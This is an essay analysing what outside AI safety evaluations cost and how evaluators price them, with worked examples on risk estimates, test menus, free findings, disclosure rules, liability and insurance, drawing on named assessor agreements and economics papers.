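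Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. He welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Access matters to the price because a year-long contract with little access may be worth less than three weeks with full access.

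The largest published sums come from Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 2026) announced that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead a team testing models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

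That is an average of at least $200m a year from each company. It is an expected investment in capacity, which could include recruiting and training people and developing methods. It isn't the price of a year's evaluations, so dividing it by a number of tests wouldn't show what developers pay for each one. Each company's yearly average is nearly three times the roughly $71m in commitments that METR raised in the six months before its August 2026 announcement.

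Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. In the same announcement, the company said the money should come from pooled or government sources instead, but that neither yet existed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Accenture is also a large customer of Anthropic's. In December 2025, Anthropic expanded the two companies' partnership, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude and to offer its programming tool, Claude Code, to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. By September 2026, according to Stanciuc, Accenture had the largest deployment of Claude Code of any customer. Because each company pays the other, it is hard to treat any single payment as an ordinary market price. The arrangement might also affect the evaluator's independence. In October, Anthropic's own list of requirements for evaluators included holding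 no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would then pay the assessors. It suggests that the fund accept only assessors that have a record in red teaming and strong security of their own, and that it approve the methods they use. It cites the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, which was initially run by an outside body, the Meridian Institute. The price for a small developer would depend on how the fund divided its costs. A contribution in proportion to revenue would be much easier to afford than an equal share.

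### What a small developer should expect to pay

A small developer should not expect an evaluator to quote any of these sums. METR's $400,000 is one part of the cost of an unusually large investigation, and the Accenture figures are for a company with far greater needs. A small developer will have to ask for quotes, which it can check against the breakdown above. It should ask how many days the evaluator expects to spend, who pays for model use and outside experts, and what a second round would cost.

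Some governments publish price lists for their approved suppliers, often including day rates for technical staff. If an evaluator or a similar firm is listed, the developer can multiply the rate by the number of days in the evaluator's quote to estimate the cost of staff time. The lists apply to public buyers, so a private company may pay more or less. They also don't show how accurate the firm's tests are, which the developer needs to know to judge whether a low rate is good value.

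Certifying a company is a different service from testing its model, so the fee for certification is not a good estimate of what testing would cost. An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, checks whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. Some customers may ask for the certificate, but it gives the developer little reason to change its estimate of the risk that the model is unsafe, because the auditor doesn't try to break the model's safeguards.

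Testing doesn't cost proportionally less for a smaller company. A developer with $1m to gain and $9m to lose, a tenth of the stakes in the running example, has the same release threshold, but every test is worth a tenth as much to it. At a starting risk estimate of 5%, the original test is worth $265,000 to this developer, so it should refuse to pay $0.5m. It should buy the test at that price only if its starting estimate is between 8.2% and 14.8%.

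The developer needs a smaller evaluation. If it has adapted a model that others have already tested thoroughly, it might ask an evaluator to look only at what the adaptation changed. Twenty days of testing, five days of negotiation and $10,000 of model use would come to $60,000. With the original error rates, this evaluation would be worth buying if the starting risk estimate were between 2.2% and 31%.

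A short evaluation will probably miss more unsafe models, but its lower price can still make it worth buying. For the small developer with a 5% risk estimate, a $60,000 test with a 10% false alarm rate is worth its price if it catches at least 35% of unsafe models. But the developer may be falsely reassured if it treats a pass as though it came from the more accurate test. A pass from a test with a 35% detection rate lowers its risk estimate only from 5% to 3.7%, whereas a pass from the original test would lower it to 1.2%.

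The developer can also do some of the work itself. The UK AI Security Institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and anyone with an engineer to spare can use it to run published tests. The developer can then hand over a working set-up and a first set of scores, which saves the evaluator some of its most expensive days of work. The evaluator's judgement is still needed to decide what to test and how to interpret a surprising result.

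### When to hire testers instead

A developer that needs many evaluations might do better to employ its own team. Suppose a team costs $3m a year, plus $0.1m for each evaluation it runs, and an outside evaluator charges $0.5m each time. With *n* evaluations a year, the two cost the same when

3 + 0.1*n* = 0.5*n*,

which gives *n* = 7.5. A developer that needs seven or fewer evaluations a year should buy them, and one that needs eight or more would save money by hiring. At three a year, the outside evaluations cost $1.5m and the team would cost $3.3m.

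All these inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on two of them.

| Yearly cost of the team | Break-even if outsiders charge $0.3m | If they charge $0.5m | If they charge $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| $3m | 15 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| $5m | 25 | 12.5 | 5.6 |

The $5m row matches what METR thought each of its lines of work could use in a year. A $1m team might have two or three people, who could hardly be experts in biology, hacking and deception all together.

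The first column matters because repeat tests cost less than the first. If a developer orders three tests for each model, and the first costs $0.5m and the others $0.2m each, it pays $0.9m per model, or an average of $0.3m per test. The break-even point is then 15 tests a year, or five models, which is more than most small developers release.

Differences in accuracy can outweigh all of this. Suppose each evaluation informs a separate release decision, with a starting risk estimate of 5% and the stakes of the running example. If the developer's own team catches 70% of unsafe models and outside evaluators catch 80%, each in-house evaluation is worth $0.45m less than an outside one. Adding that loss to the $0.1m running cost gives $0.55m, which is more than the outside evaluators charge, so the team would never pay for itself, however many evaluations it ran. If the team caught 85% because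 it knew the product well, each in-house evaluation would be worth $0.225m more than an outside one, and the break-even point would fall from 7.5 to 4.8 evaluations.

A developer launching in two months can't recruit a team, teach it the product and have it test the model in time, so it will need an outside evaluator for that launch even if it decides to hire. Later, the in-house team could make outside testing cheaper by setting up the evaluator's access, running the routine tests and explaining the system.

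A developer large enough for its own team can still buy some evaluations. Ten a year cost $5m from outside evaluators or $4m from its own team. If the team runs eight and the developer buys two, the total is $4.8m, so each outside evaluation adds $0.4m to the cost of doing all ten in-house. For the developer with a 30% starting risk estimate and a team that repeats its own blind spot, a test by an outsider with different blind spots was worth about $3.3m more than the repeat test it replaced.

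## How an evaluator sets a price when developers differ in their risk estimates

The running example's price of $0.5m reflects what a test costs to run. An evaluator with no competitors could charge much more, up to what the result is worth to the developer. But that value depends on the developer's risk estimate, which the evaluator can't see, and developers with identical products and stakes can differ more than tenfold in what they would pay. The prices below come from economic models and invented payoffs, and they assume that the developer uses the report only to decide whether to release its product.

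### One price for four developers

Suppose four developers are considering buying the test from the running example. All face the same stakes as in that example and differ only in their starting risk estimates. As calculated earlier, the test is worth $0.46m to a developer whose estimate is 2%, $2.65m at 5%, $6.3m at 10% and $0.9m at 30%.

An evaluator that knew these figures could charge each developer the full amount the evaluation is worth to it and collect $10.31m in total. Asking the developers for their estimates wouldn't help, because the one that estimates its risk at 10% could save millions by claiming 2%. If the evaluator has to set one price for everyone, and running a test costs it nothing, four prices are worth considering.

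| Price | Developers that buy | Revenue | Value left unrealised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.3m | 10% | $6.3m | $4.01m |
| $2.65m | 5%, 10% | $5.3m | $1.36m |
| $0.9m | 5%, 10%, 30% | $2.7m | $0.46m |
| $0.46m | All four | $1.84m | 0 |

A sole evaluator earns the most by charging $6.3m and selling a single test to the developer most torn between releasing and holding back. The other three developers go without tests that would have been worth a combined $4.01m to them and cost nothing to provide. If each test cost $0.5m to provide, the evaluator would still choose the top price, where it would make $5.8m, compared with $4.3m at the next price down.

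If several evaluators offered equally good tests and competition pushed the price down to that $0.5m cost, three developers would buy, gaining a combined $8.35m after paying. The developer with the 2% risk estimate would still be right not to buy.

A developer's risk estimate is worth money in a negotiation. An evaluator needs documents about the model to plan its work, but these may also show how undecided the developer is. The developer should therefore agree on the price, or at least a maximum, before handing them over.

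### A quick screen and a full assessment

An evaluator can often earn more by offering a menu of different tests, each with its own price. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2018), in *The Design and Price of Information*, worked out the menu that earns a sole seller the most. In their model, the seller posts the menu, and the buyer chooses and pays for a test before seeing the result and making its decision. The price can't depend on the result, the buyer's decision or how things turn out. The seller can make a test as accurate as it likes at no cost.

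The seller's most profitable menu always includes a test that never errs. Every buyer values that test most, so a seller whose most expensive test was less accurate could replace it with a perfect one and charge more. When the buyer has two options and there are two possible states, any cheaper test on the menu makes only one kind of error.

If the only developers are the two that estimate the risk at 5% and 30%, a perfect test is worth $4.5m to the first, which would otherwise release its model, and $7m to the second, which would otherwise hold back. If the evaluator sells only the perfect test, its best price is $4.5m, at which both developers buy and it earns $9m. With the following menu, it earns $11m.

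| Test | Unsafe models caught | Safe models flagged | Price | Worth to the developer at 5% | Worth to the developer at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen | 88.9% | 0 | $4m | $4m | $4m |
| Full assessment | 100% | 0 | $7m | $4.5m | $7m |

The developer at 5% buys the screen and the developer at 30% buys the full assessment. (Each is only just willing to pay, so in practice the evaluator would knock a little off both prices.)

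The evaluator sells the developer with the 5% risk estimate an imperfect screen, although it could provide a perfect test at no extra cost. If it offered the perfect test at the screen's price, the developer with the 30% estimate would buy at that price too, and revenue would fall to $8m. The screen misses one unsafe model in nine. This flaw costs the first developer only $0.5m on average, because it thinks its model is probably safe. It costs the second developer $3m on average, which equals the difference between the two prices, so that developer gains nothing by switching to the screen.

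To find the right level of accuracy, the evaluator can start with a screen that the developer at 30% wouldn't take for free. If the screen catches 74% of unsafe models, a pass leaves that developer at the 10% release threshold, so the screen is worthless to it. The developer at 5% would pay $3.33m. The evaluator can then improve the screen and raise its price until the developer at 30% is about to switch. With *p*₁ for the lower estimate and *p*₂ for the higher one, this happens at a detection rate of

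(*p*₂*L* − (1 − *p*₂)*B*) / ((*p*₂ − *p*₁)*L*),

which is 20/22.5, or 88.9%.

A simple way to build such a screen is to check for fewer dangers. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that tells lenders about new problems on a borrower's record and sells versions that monitor different numbers of possible problems. If a lender should refuse anyone with a problem, a version that leaves some out will let through bad borrowers but never turn away a good one. Similarly, suppose every unsafe model has one of nine equally likely faults, and the evaluator can detect each without error. It can make the quick screen by checking for eight of them.

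With all four developers in the market, the screen that brings in the most revenue is much weaker. A perfect test is worth $1.8m to the developer at 2% risk, $4.5m at 5%, $9m at 10% and $7m at 30%. The best single price is therefore $7m, which the developers at 10% and 30% pay, for a total of $14m. Adding a $2m screen that checks for only four of the nine faults raises the total to $16m, because the developer at 5% buys the screen and the other two still buy the full assessment. The developer at 2% buys nothing. The screen has to be this weak because the developer at 10% would switch to a better one.

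No test is perfect, but an evaluator can still offer a menu by selling verdicts based on different cut-offs for a single risk score. Suppose a lenient cut-off gives the error rates of the running example, and a strict one catches 95% of unsafe models but flags 30% of safe ones. If the evaluator charges $2.65m for the lenient verdict and $3.55m for the strict one, the developers who estimate the risk at 5% and 10% buy the lenient verdict and the developer who estimates it at 30% buys the strict one, for a total of $8.85m. If the evaluator instead gave every buyer the score, it could earn at most $7.95m with a single price. An evaluator may therefore have a commercial reason to report only a verdict and withhold the score, so a developer should ask for the score before agreeing on a price.

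### When the full test is enough

Offering a menu of tests doesn't help the evaluator if all the developers would make the same decision without a test. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 2% and another at 5%, and both would release untested. A screen with no false alarms, however weak, is worth two and a half times as much to the developer at 5% as to the one at 2%. If the evaluator adds a cheaper screen for the developer at 2%, every dollar it earns from that sale forces it to cut the price of the full test by $1.50 to keep the developer at 5% from switching. It does better to sell only the full test, at $4.5m, and lose the developer at 2%. If more than 60% of developers were at 2%, it would do better to cut the price to $1.8m and sell the full test to everyone.

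The mix of buyers also matters when developers would make different decisions without a test. In the market with estimates of 5% and 30%, if more than five in six developers are at 5%, the evaluator should drop the menu and sell everyone the full test at $4.5m. If estimates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it should also sell only the full test at $4.5m, and developers between 5% and 55% would buy it. Bergemann and colleagues found that offering a second test tends to be useful when buyers' beliefs fall into separate clusters, for instance when most buyers are already fairly sure of the answer either way. With two states and two options, the seller never needs more than two tests.

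An evaluator that doesn't know how developers' estimates are distributed can offer only the full test without losing too much revenue. *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2022) finds that this always earns at least half as much as the best menu when there are two states and two options. In the example with four developers, it earns $14m of a possible $16m. The guarantee weakens as buyers gain options, such as fixing the model and then releasing it, and in the worst case the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of options. With three states (say safe, dangerous in biology and dangerous in hacking), selling only the full test doesn't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best revenue, although it is still best in a simple case where every combination of beliefs is equally common.

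Some developers have many more than two options, such as one deciding how many customers to admit to a trial. *Selling Information* (2018) finds that when a buyer has a continuous choice like this, the best menu can contain many tests. Each test on that menu gives conclusive evidence against what its buyer already believes and weaker evidence for it. A developer that thinks its model is probably safe would get a test in which a flag is certain to be right but a pass could be wrong.

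Cai and Velegkas give an efficient method for calculating a good menu from any list of buyer types, options and states, even when buyers have different payoffs. But the evaluator has to supply the list and estimate how common each type is, which is harder because a handful of past customers provides little evidence.

### Developers that differ in other ways

Developers may agree about the risk but differ in what they stand to gain or lose. In the simplest case, one company's stakes are a tenth of another's, so any test, strong or weak, is worth a tenth as much to the first company. Offering a weaker version then doesn't help the evaluator distinguish between the two, so the evaluator should sell only the full test.

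Yang (2026), in *Screening Frontiers*, studies buyers who share an estimate but privately know what decision they face. He considers tests that report the truth with some probability and otherwise give a random answer. In a symmetric setting where all states are initially equally likely, a menu of these noisy tests is best for the seller if the buyers who value information most also make decisions that are more sensitive to it. In the opposite case, the seller should offer only full information. But when buyers differ only in their beliefs, adding this kind of noise never helps the seller.

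A developer might also plan some tests of its own and buy outside help before it sees the results. *Selling Supplemental Information* (Skënderaj, 2026) shows that when such a buyer has two options, a seller can capture the full value of the extra information without knowing which tests the buyer has. In the paper's example, 30% of a concert promoter's customers are students who would pay $50, and 70% are professionals who would pay $100. The promoter may already know which customers live in houses and which in flats. A data broker offers complete data for $15 per customer and data on marital status for $11.60. Marital status is worth nothing on its own, but combined with the housing data it identifies every customer's group. A promoter that has the housing data therefore buys the marital data, one without it buys the complete data, and each pays the full value of what it buys.

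An evaluator could do the same with a supplement that covers only what a developer's own tests would miss. The supplement might be worth buying at a lower price than a full evaluation, but the lower price isn't necessarily a bargain.

### Free preliminary findings

An evaluator might run a first test of the model for free, hoping that a worrying result will make the developer pay for more. If the developer uses the results only for its own decision, and both sides start from the same risk estimate, this can't raise the evaluator's average revenue above what it could earn by selling all the tests together. Milchtaich (2026), in *Freemium Model for Information Provision*, proves this for a seller that can offer any test.

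Good news lowers the developer's willingness to pay. Suppose a developer estimates the risk at 5%, and a free finding will move that estimate to either 0 or 10%, with equal chances. The developer would pay $9m for a perfect test at 10% and nothing at 0. The average is $4.5m, the same as it would have paid without the finding. A more alarming finding can reduce the average price the evaluator can charge. If the finding moves the estimate to 30% one time in six and to 0 otherwise, the average falls to about $1.2m.

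With the running example's imperfect test, a free finding can create a sale. The developer that puts the risk at 1% would pay nothing for the test alone. Suppose a free first look raised its estimate to 10% one time in ten and cleared the model otherwise. The evaluator could then sell the test for $6.3m in the one case in ten, which averages $0.63m over all cases. But the first look and the test together are worth the same $0.63m to the developer in advance, so the evaluator could have sold them as a package.

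An evaluator can earn more by giving some information away if someone other than the buyer acts on it. In Milchtaich's example, a judge will convict a defendant if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The chance is now 80%, so a prosecutor who wants a conviction has no reason to pay for an investigation. But if an investigator first publishes evidence that sometimes lowers the chance to just under 50%, the prosecutor will then pay for more work that might raise it again. If a conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor, the investigator can earn up to 0.4 on average, and the prosecutor loses at least as much from the free evidence as the investigator gains. A developer would be in a similar position if its customers saw an evaluator's preliminary finding and used it to decide whether to buy the model.

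The other exception is disagreement about the risk. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025), in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, describe a manager who must decide whether to update a firewall. The manager is 90% sure of the right answer, while the seller of a firewall test thinks the chances are even. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so the manager would pay 0.1 for a perfect test. The seller instead offers a free first test that will either settle the question or leave the manager only 50% sure, and then willing to pay 0.5 for a perfect test. The manager thinks the chance of ending up 50% sure is 20%, but the seller thinks it is 5/9. The seller therefore expects revenue to rise from 0.1 to about 0.28.

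The same approach works on an overconfident developer. Suppose the developer puts the risk at 1%, the evaluator puts it at 10%, and the evaluator is right. The developer would pay $0.9m for a perfect test. The evaluator instead offers a free screen that catches every unsafe model but also flags one safe model in eleven. A flag raises the developer's estimate to 10%, and it will then pay $9m for the perfect test. The developer expects a flag 10% of the time, for an average cost of $0.9m, but flags will actually occur about 18% of the time, for an average cost of $1.64m.

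Rivera Mora and Rodriguez argue that a ban on free samples could protect buyers from overpaying in this way. The case for a ban is weaker in AI safety. The developer in this example still does about $7.4m better on average than if it had released the model untested. If the perfect test cost $1m to run, the evaluator would lose money selling it to this developer for $0.9m, and a free finding might be the only way to get the model tested. A developer should take a worrying free finding seriously, but should also get a second quote for the follow-up work.

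### Paying for work that nobody can inspect

A buyer who examines information before buying it already has it. Economists trace this problem, the buyer's inspection paradox, to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). It would apply directly to an evaluator that had already found a jailbreak and wanted to sell the details.

Most evaluations produce their findings only after the developer signs the contract. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that buyers can often judge in advance whether information is relevant, and that their main uncertainty is whether the seller can obtain it and will report it reliably.

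That uncertainty is a serious problem for evaluations because the menus above work only if the contract can specify how accurate each test is. A contract can fix the number of days, the dangers to cover and the tools to use, but neither side can observe the detection rate. Suppose an evaluator charged the developer with the 30% risk estimate $7m for the full assessment but delivered the quick screen. The model would pass 73.3% of the time instead of 70%, a difference no single customer could notice. The developer would lose $3m on average from unsafe models that the screen missed.

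An evaluator could prove its skill with a free demonstration, for example on models with planted faults. Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026), in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, examine when data sellers will offer free samples to show the quality of their data. In their model, sellers must commit to a number of samples before they know how good their data will be for a particular buyer. A poor sample can lose the sale, and even a good one that helps to win it may lead the buyer to decide that less data is enough. In some conditions no seller offers any samples, but with enough competitors they all offer as many as they can. If evaluation works similarly, evaluators have little reason to offer demonstrations during the current shortage of evaluators, and developers will have to ask for them.

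Even when a buyer can inspect information before paying for it, the seller chooses what to show. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh discuss a market in which an AI agent reads the information and decides for the buyer whether to purchase it. This could suit reports that already exist, such as an earlier evaluation of a model that the developer has since adapted. In one of their examples, an event has a 10% chance of happening. One piece of evidence raises that to 40%, and a second, which the seller also has, would lower it to 20%. The seller earns more by showing only the first. An evaluator might likewise describe an alarming jailbreak without mentioning that an ordinary filter stops it, so a developer should ask what other tests the evaluator ran and what they found.

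### Why actual prices may be lower

The models assume a single seller that maximizes revenue and can run tests at no cost. Evaluators are few, which gives them some power over price, but the other two assumptions fit them badly. Staff time and model use cost money, so a short evaluation may be cheaper because it takes less work. A developer can check whether a price reflects the work or the value of the answer by asking for a quote that covers one more danger. If the extra work would take ten days at $2,000 a day but the quote rises by $3m, the evaluator is charging for what the answer is worth.

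Free testing also holds prices down. If a government institute gives the developer with the 5% risk estimate one free test, a second test with the same accuracy is worth only $0.14m to that developer.

Some of the best-known evaluators don't try to maximise revenue. METR, for example, charges developers no fee. A non-profit with unlimited staff could test all four developers' models and produce the full $10.31m of value. If it had time to test only one, it would have to choose without using price to identify the developer that needs the test most. A test given to a developer chosen at random would be worth about $2.6m on average, compared with $6.3m if it went to the highest bidder.

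Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators that choose their own work give weight to how risky a system seems. In the running example, such an evaluator would test the model of the developer that estimates a 30% risk. That developer would hold its model back without a test but release it after a pass, so testing would raise the chance of an unsafe release from zero to 6%. The developer that estimates a 5% risk would release without a test, so testing its model would cut the chance of an unsafe release from 5% to 1%. A non-profit that mainly wants to prevent harm should therefore consider what each developer would do without a test, as well as how dangerous its model seems.

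## When the report is meant for customers, regulators or courts

In the running example, a developer with a starting risk estimate of 1% had no reason to buy a test, because it would release its model even after a flag. That changes if someone else wants to see the result. Suppose a hospital group will sign a contract worth $2m in extra profit, but only if an outside evaluator passes the model. The model has an 89.3% chance of passing, so the test is worth about $1.79m to the developer, even though it can't change the developer's decision to release.

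### What a pass is worth to a customer

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes uncertainty about AI risk as a major barrier to adoption by large companies. Some suppliers have promised customers unlimited compensation for losses to keep sales up. A convincing outside report might provide some of the same reassurance more cheaply.

Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment at its average return minus a penalty for risk. The penalty is the standard deviation of the return multiplied by λ, a number that measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a customer with λ = 0.5 gains $1m if a model is safe and loses $4m if it is unsafe. If the chance that the model is unsafe is 5%, the average return is $0.75m and the standard deviation is $1.09m, so the customer would pay at most about $0.2m for the model. If the model passes an evaluation and that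 chance falls to 1.2%, the customer would pay up to $0.67m. More than half of the increase comes from the smaller penalty. A cautious customer can therefore value a report more highly than the developer does.

Charnock and colleagues observe that frontier companies increasingly use results from outside evaluations to persuade governments and others that their models are safe enough to release.

### What a flag can cost

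A free test can't leave a developer worse off on average if only the developer sees the result, because the developer can ignore a flag. It may not be able to ignore a flag that a court could later see. Suppose a court would add $50m to the damages if a developer released an unsafe model despite a flag, because the flag proves the developer knew of the danger.

For the developer whose initial risk estimate is 1%, a flag raises the estimate to 7.5%. The possible loss is now $140m, which lowers the release threshold to 6.7%, so the developer holds the flagged model back. Even if the test is free, the developer is then $0.27m worse off on average, the same as the earlier figure for acting on every flag, so it does better without the test.

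The extra damages discourage only developers that would have released despite a flag, not the developer at 5%, which would have stopped. Courts could remove the incentive to avoid testing by adding the same $50m when a developer releases an unsafe model without any test. The test would then be worth $0.23m to the developer at 1%, which is less than the $0.5m price, but the developer would no longer turn down a free test.

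### Why silence can look like bad news

Publishing a pass but keeping quiet about a flag can fail, because buyers may take a missing report as a bad sign. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why in separate papers in 1981. Suppose ten developers have models worth $1m, $2m and so on up to $10m. Each developer knows what its model is worth, but buyers know only the range. If buyers pay the average of $5.5m for a model without a report, the five best developers will publish proof that theirs is worth more. The average of the rest then falls to $3m, so the next two publish as well. This continues until only the developer with the $1m model stays silent, because it has nothing to gain by publishing.

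This result holds only if every developer has evidence and can publish it for free. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) reviews later work that relaxes both conditions. In these models, some owners stay silent because disclosure is expensive, and others because they have no evidence. In a 1994 model by Steven Shavell, owners differ in what a test would cost them and buyers can't see that cost, so silence may mean only that the test was too expensive.

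How much a customer should infer when a developer publishes no test result therefore depends on how many developers get tested. In the table, every model has a starting risk of 5%, and the developers that buy the running example's test publish the result only if the model passes.

| Share of developers that test | Risk of a model with no published report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 18.5% |
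| 100% | 29.6% |

A customer that refuses any model with a risk above 10% would start rejecting developers that report no test results once about 65% of developers test their models. Few small developers can find an evaluator at present, so customers can infer little about risk when they report no results. As testing spreads, small developers that still report none will lose more customers, even if their models are no worse.

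### Paying to test and paying again to publish

An evaluator can profit from this suspicion. Haghpanah and colleagues study an owner selling an asset to competing buyers when neither side knows its value. The evaluator can charge one fee for testing the asset and another for a certificate that lets the owner prove the score to buyers. Buyers who see no score can't tell whether the owner skipped the test or hid the result.

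In their example, the asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. If the asset is an AI model and the unit is $10m, buyers with no other information would pay $5m. Suppose an evaluator offers a perfect test for free but charges $4.9m for the certificate. If buyers still paid $5m for a model with no certificate, every developer would take the test. A developer with a good result would buy the certificate, sell the model for $10m and keep $5.1m, while one with a bad result would keep it quiet and sell the model without a certificate for $5m.

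Buyers can work this out too, so they conclude that a developer with no certificate has had a bad result and offer nothing. The developer now keeps $5.1m half the time and gets nothing the other half, for an average of $2.55m. The evaluator collects an average of $2.45m. Buyers break even, as they did before, so the evaluator's whole income comes out of the developer's $5m.

The evaluator could try to capture nearly all the value by charging almost $5m for the test and nothing for the certificate. If buyers expected every developer to pay, they would take a missing certificate as a sign of failure, so each developer would have to pay. But if buyers expected no developer to pay, they would offer $5m for an untested model, and no developer would buy the test. Haghpanah and colleagues prove that any pair of fees that could bring in nearly all the value could also bring in almost nothing. To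 maximize its guaranteed revenue, the evaluator uses a deliberately imprecise test with many possible scores and always charges for disclosure, though it may run the test for free.

The developer could decline the test and still sell for $5m if it had a way to show buyers that it never ordered one, such as a public register of commissioned evaluations. Knowing both fees in advance isn't enough, because the developer already knows them in the example.

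A developer that already knows how good its AI model is, perhaps from its own testers, may face a different problem. In a 1999 economic model by Alessandro Lizzeri, a seller knows the quality of its product and must publish any test score, and buyers can see whether it took the test. Sellers that skip the test look bad, and the evaluator can take the entire gain from the sale with a test that reveals almost nothing.

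These results come from models, not from the contracts of AI evaluators. Haghpanah and colleagues also assume that the sale goes ahead whatever the score, whereas a safety evaluation can stop a harmful release, which benefits everyone. Still, the models show that evaluators could make good money from certificates that help nobody else, so a thriving market in AI safety certificates wouldn't prove that the certificates are useful.

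### When compulsory disclosure discourages testing

Making developers publish results they would otherwise hide can backfire, as Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985. They considered a seller that doesn't know the quality of its product and can take a test that reveals it completely. The seller takes the test and publishes the result if disclosure is voluntary, but doesn't take the test if disclosure is compulsory.

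If developers must publish any test results they have, buyers know that a model with no published result hasn't been tested. In the $10m example, they pay $5m for it. Testing would bring in $10m or nothing, which also averages $5m, and the developer would have to pay for the test, so it is better off not testing. If publishing is voluntary, a developer that hasn't tested its model can't prove that. Buyers assume that it is hiding a bad result, so it has to test.

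The argument is weaker when the developer needs the result for its own decision. At a starting risk of 5%, the test in the running example is worth $2.15m to the developer after paying for it, and has a 13.5% chance of raising a flag. The developer would still buy the test under a compulsory rule unless a published flag cost it more than about $16m in other business. The rule is more likely to deter a developer that gains little from the test itself.

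A regulator could also ask to see the results in confidence. The developer would then lose no customers over a flag, but customers would learn nothing from the report.

The most direct response is to require testing as well as publication of the results. Developers then can't choose to stay ignorant, and the publication rule no longer affects how many of them test. Whether the testing requirement is worth the cost depends on how much testing developers would do without it, which depends largely on who bears the losses.

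### When other people bear most of the loss

Suppose an unsafe release does $90m of harm but the developer bears only $30m of it, because some victims can't prove their case or never sue. At a starting risk of 5%, the test now gives the developer a 4% chance of avoiding a $30m loss, which is worth $1.2m. False alarms still cost the developer $0.95m, so the test is worth $0.25m to it. The test is worth $2.65m to everyone together, including the developer. At a price of $0.5m, the developer doesn't buy it, and everyone together is $2.15m worse off than if the developer had bought the test.

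| Loss the developer bears | Its release threshold | Value of the test to it | Buys at $0.5m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | 33.3% | 0 | No |
| $30m | 25% | $0.25m | No |
| $60m | 14.3% | $1.45m | Yes |
| $90m | 10% | $2.65m | Yes |

A developer that would bear $30m in losses buys the test only if its starting risk is at least 6%. For society as a whole, the test is worth its price once the starting risk reaches 2.1%. Developers whose starting risk falls between those figures therefore release models without testing them, though they ought to.

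At higher risks, the developer may buy a test that does harm. At a 40% risk, it would hold the model back without a test. A pass lowers its estimate to 12.9%, below its own 25% threshold, so it releases the model. The test is worth $3m to the developer, but releasing the model after a pass leaves everyone together $1.8m worse off, even before counting the test's price, because a 12.9% risk is too high when the full $90m is counted. More testing helps only if the developer applies a sensible threshold to the result.

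These figures include no gain from a launch to anyone but the developer. If a safe release were also worth $10m to the public, false alarms would cost twice as much, and the test's value to everyone at 5% would fall to $1.7m, still well above its price.

### Liability, insurance, subsidies and compulsory tests

The simplest remedy is to make the developer pay for more of the harm. At a starting risk of 5%, the developer would buy the test if it bore at least $36.25m, about 40% of the total. To prevent the harmful launch at a starting risk of 40%, it would have to bear more than $67.5m, three-quarters of the total, because only then would it hold back a model that had passed the test. But a company can't pay out more than it has. If a small developer's assets are worth $20m, the test is worth nothing to it at a starting risk of 5%, however strict the law.

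Compulsory insurance could fill that gap if the insurer based premiums on test results. To cover a $90m loss at a 5% risk, an insurer would need a premium of $4.5m before costs and profit. After a pass, the premium could fall to about $1.04m. A developer offered these terms would gain the full $2.65m from the test. If the insurer charged everyone the same, the developer would have no reason to test, because the insurer would pay for any harm.

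Tomei and colleagues cite cyber insurance as a precedent, since insurers charge less to companies with good security and refuse to cover some of those without it. They say AI is harder to insure because insurers struggle to assess opaque systems and courts have yet to settle who is liable for what. Many companies also build on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

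A subsidy costs less to arrange. Paying half the price of the test would be just enough to persuade the developer at 5% to buy it, if that developer bears $30m of the loss. If it bore only $20m, it would ignore a flag, so even a free test would achieve nothing. A free test could also encourage the bad launch at 40%. A government that pays for tests should therefore set a condition on what the developer does with the result.

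A compulsory test reaches developers that would refuse a subsidy, but it also reaches those whose models don't need testing. For a model with a 1% risk, the $0.5m is wasted. If every model had a risk of either 1% or 5%, compulsory testing would pay for itself as long as at least 19% of models were at 5%. The cost falls hardest on small companies. A developer with a tenth of the example's stakes earns $0.5m on average from releasing a model with a 5% risk untested. A compulsory $0.5m test would cut that to about $0.27m, even after counting the losses the test avoids.

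Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a market in which one provider supplies a model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies bear the cost when the model gives bad advice. Both they and the provider can pay for safety training, but the provider's spending helps every agency, while an agency's spending helps only itself. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits. The provider may spend too little because it can't recover the full benefit through its fees.

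The same could happen with evaluations. Imagine that a $0.5m test of the provider's model would save five agencies $0.2m each. If the provider could recover only $0.4m of that $1m through higher fees, it would decline to test. The agencies could pay for the test themselves at $0.1m each and still save $0.1m each, but each would prefer the other four to pay. A small developer that adapts someone else's model shouldn't assume that the provider has tested it as thoroughly as its customers would want.

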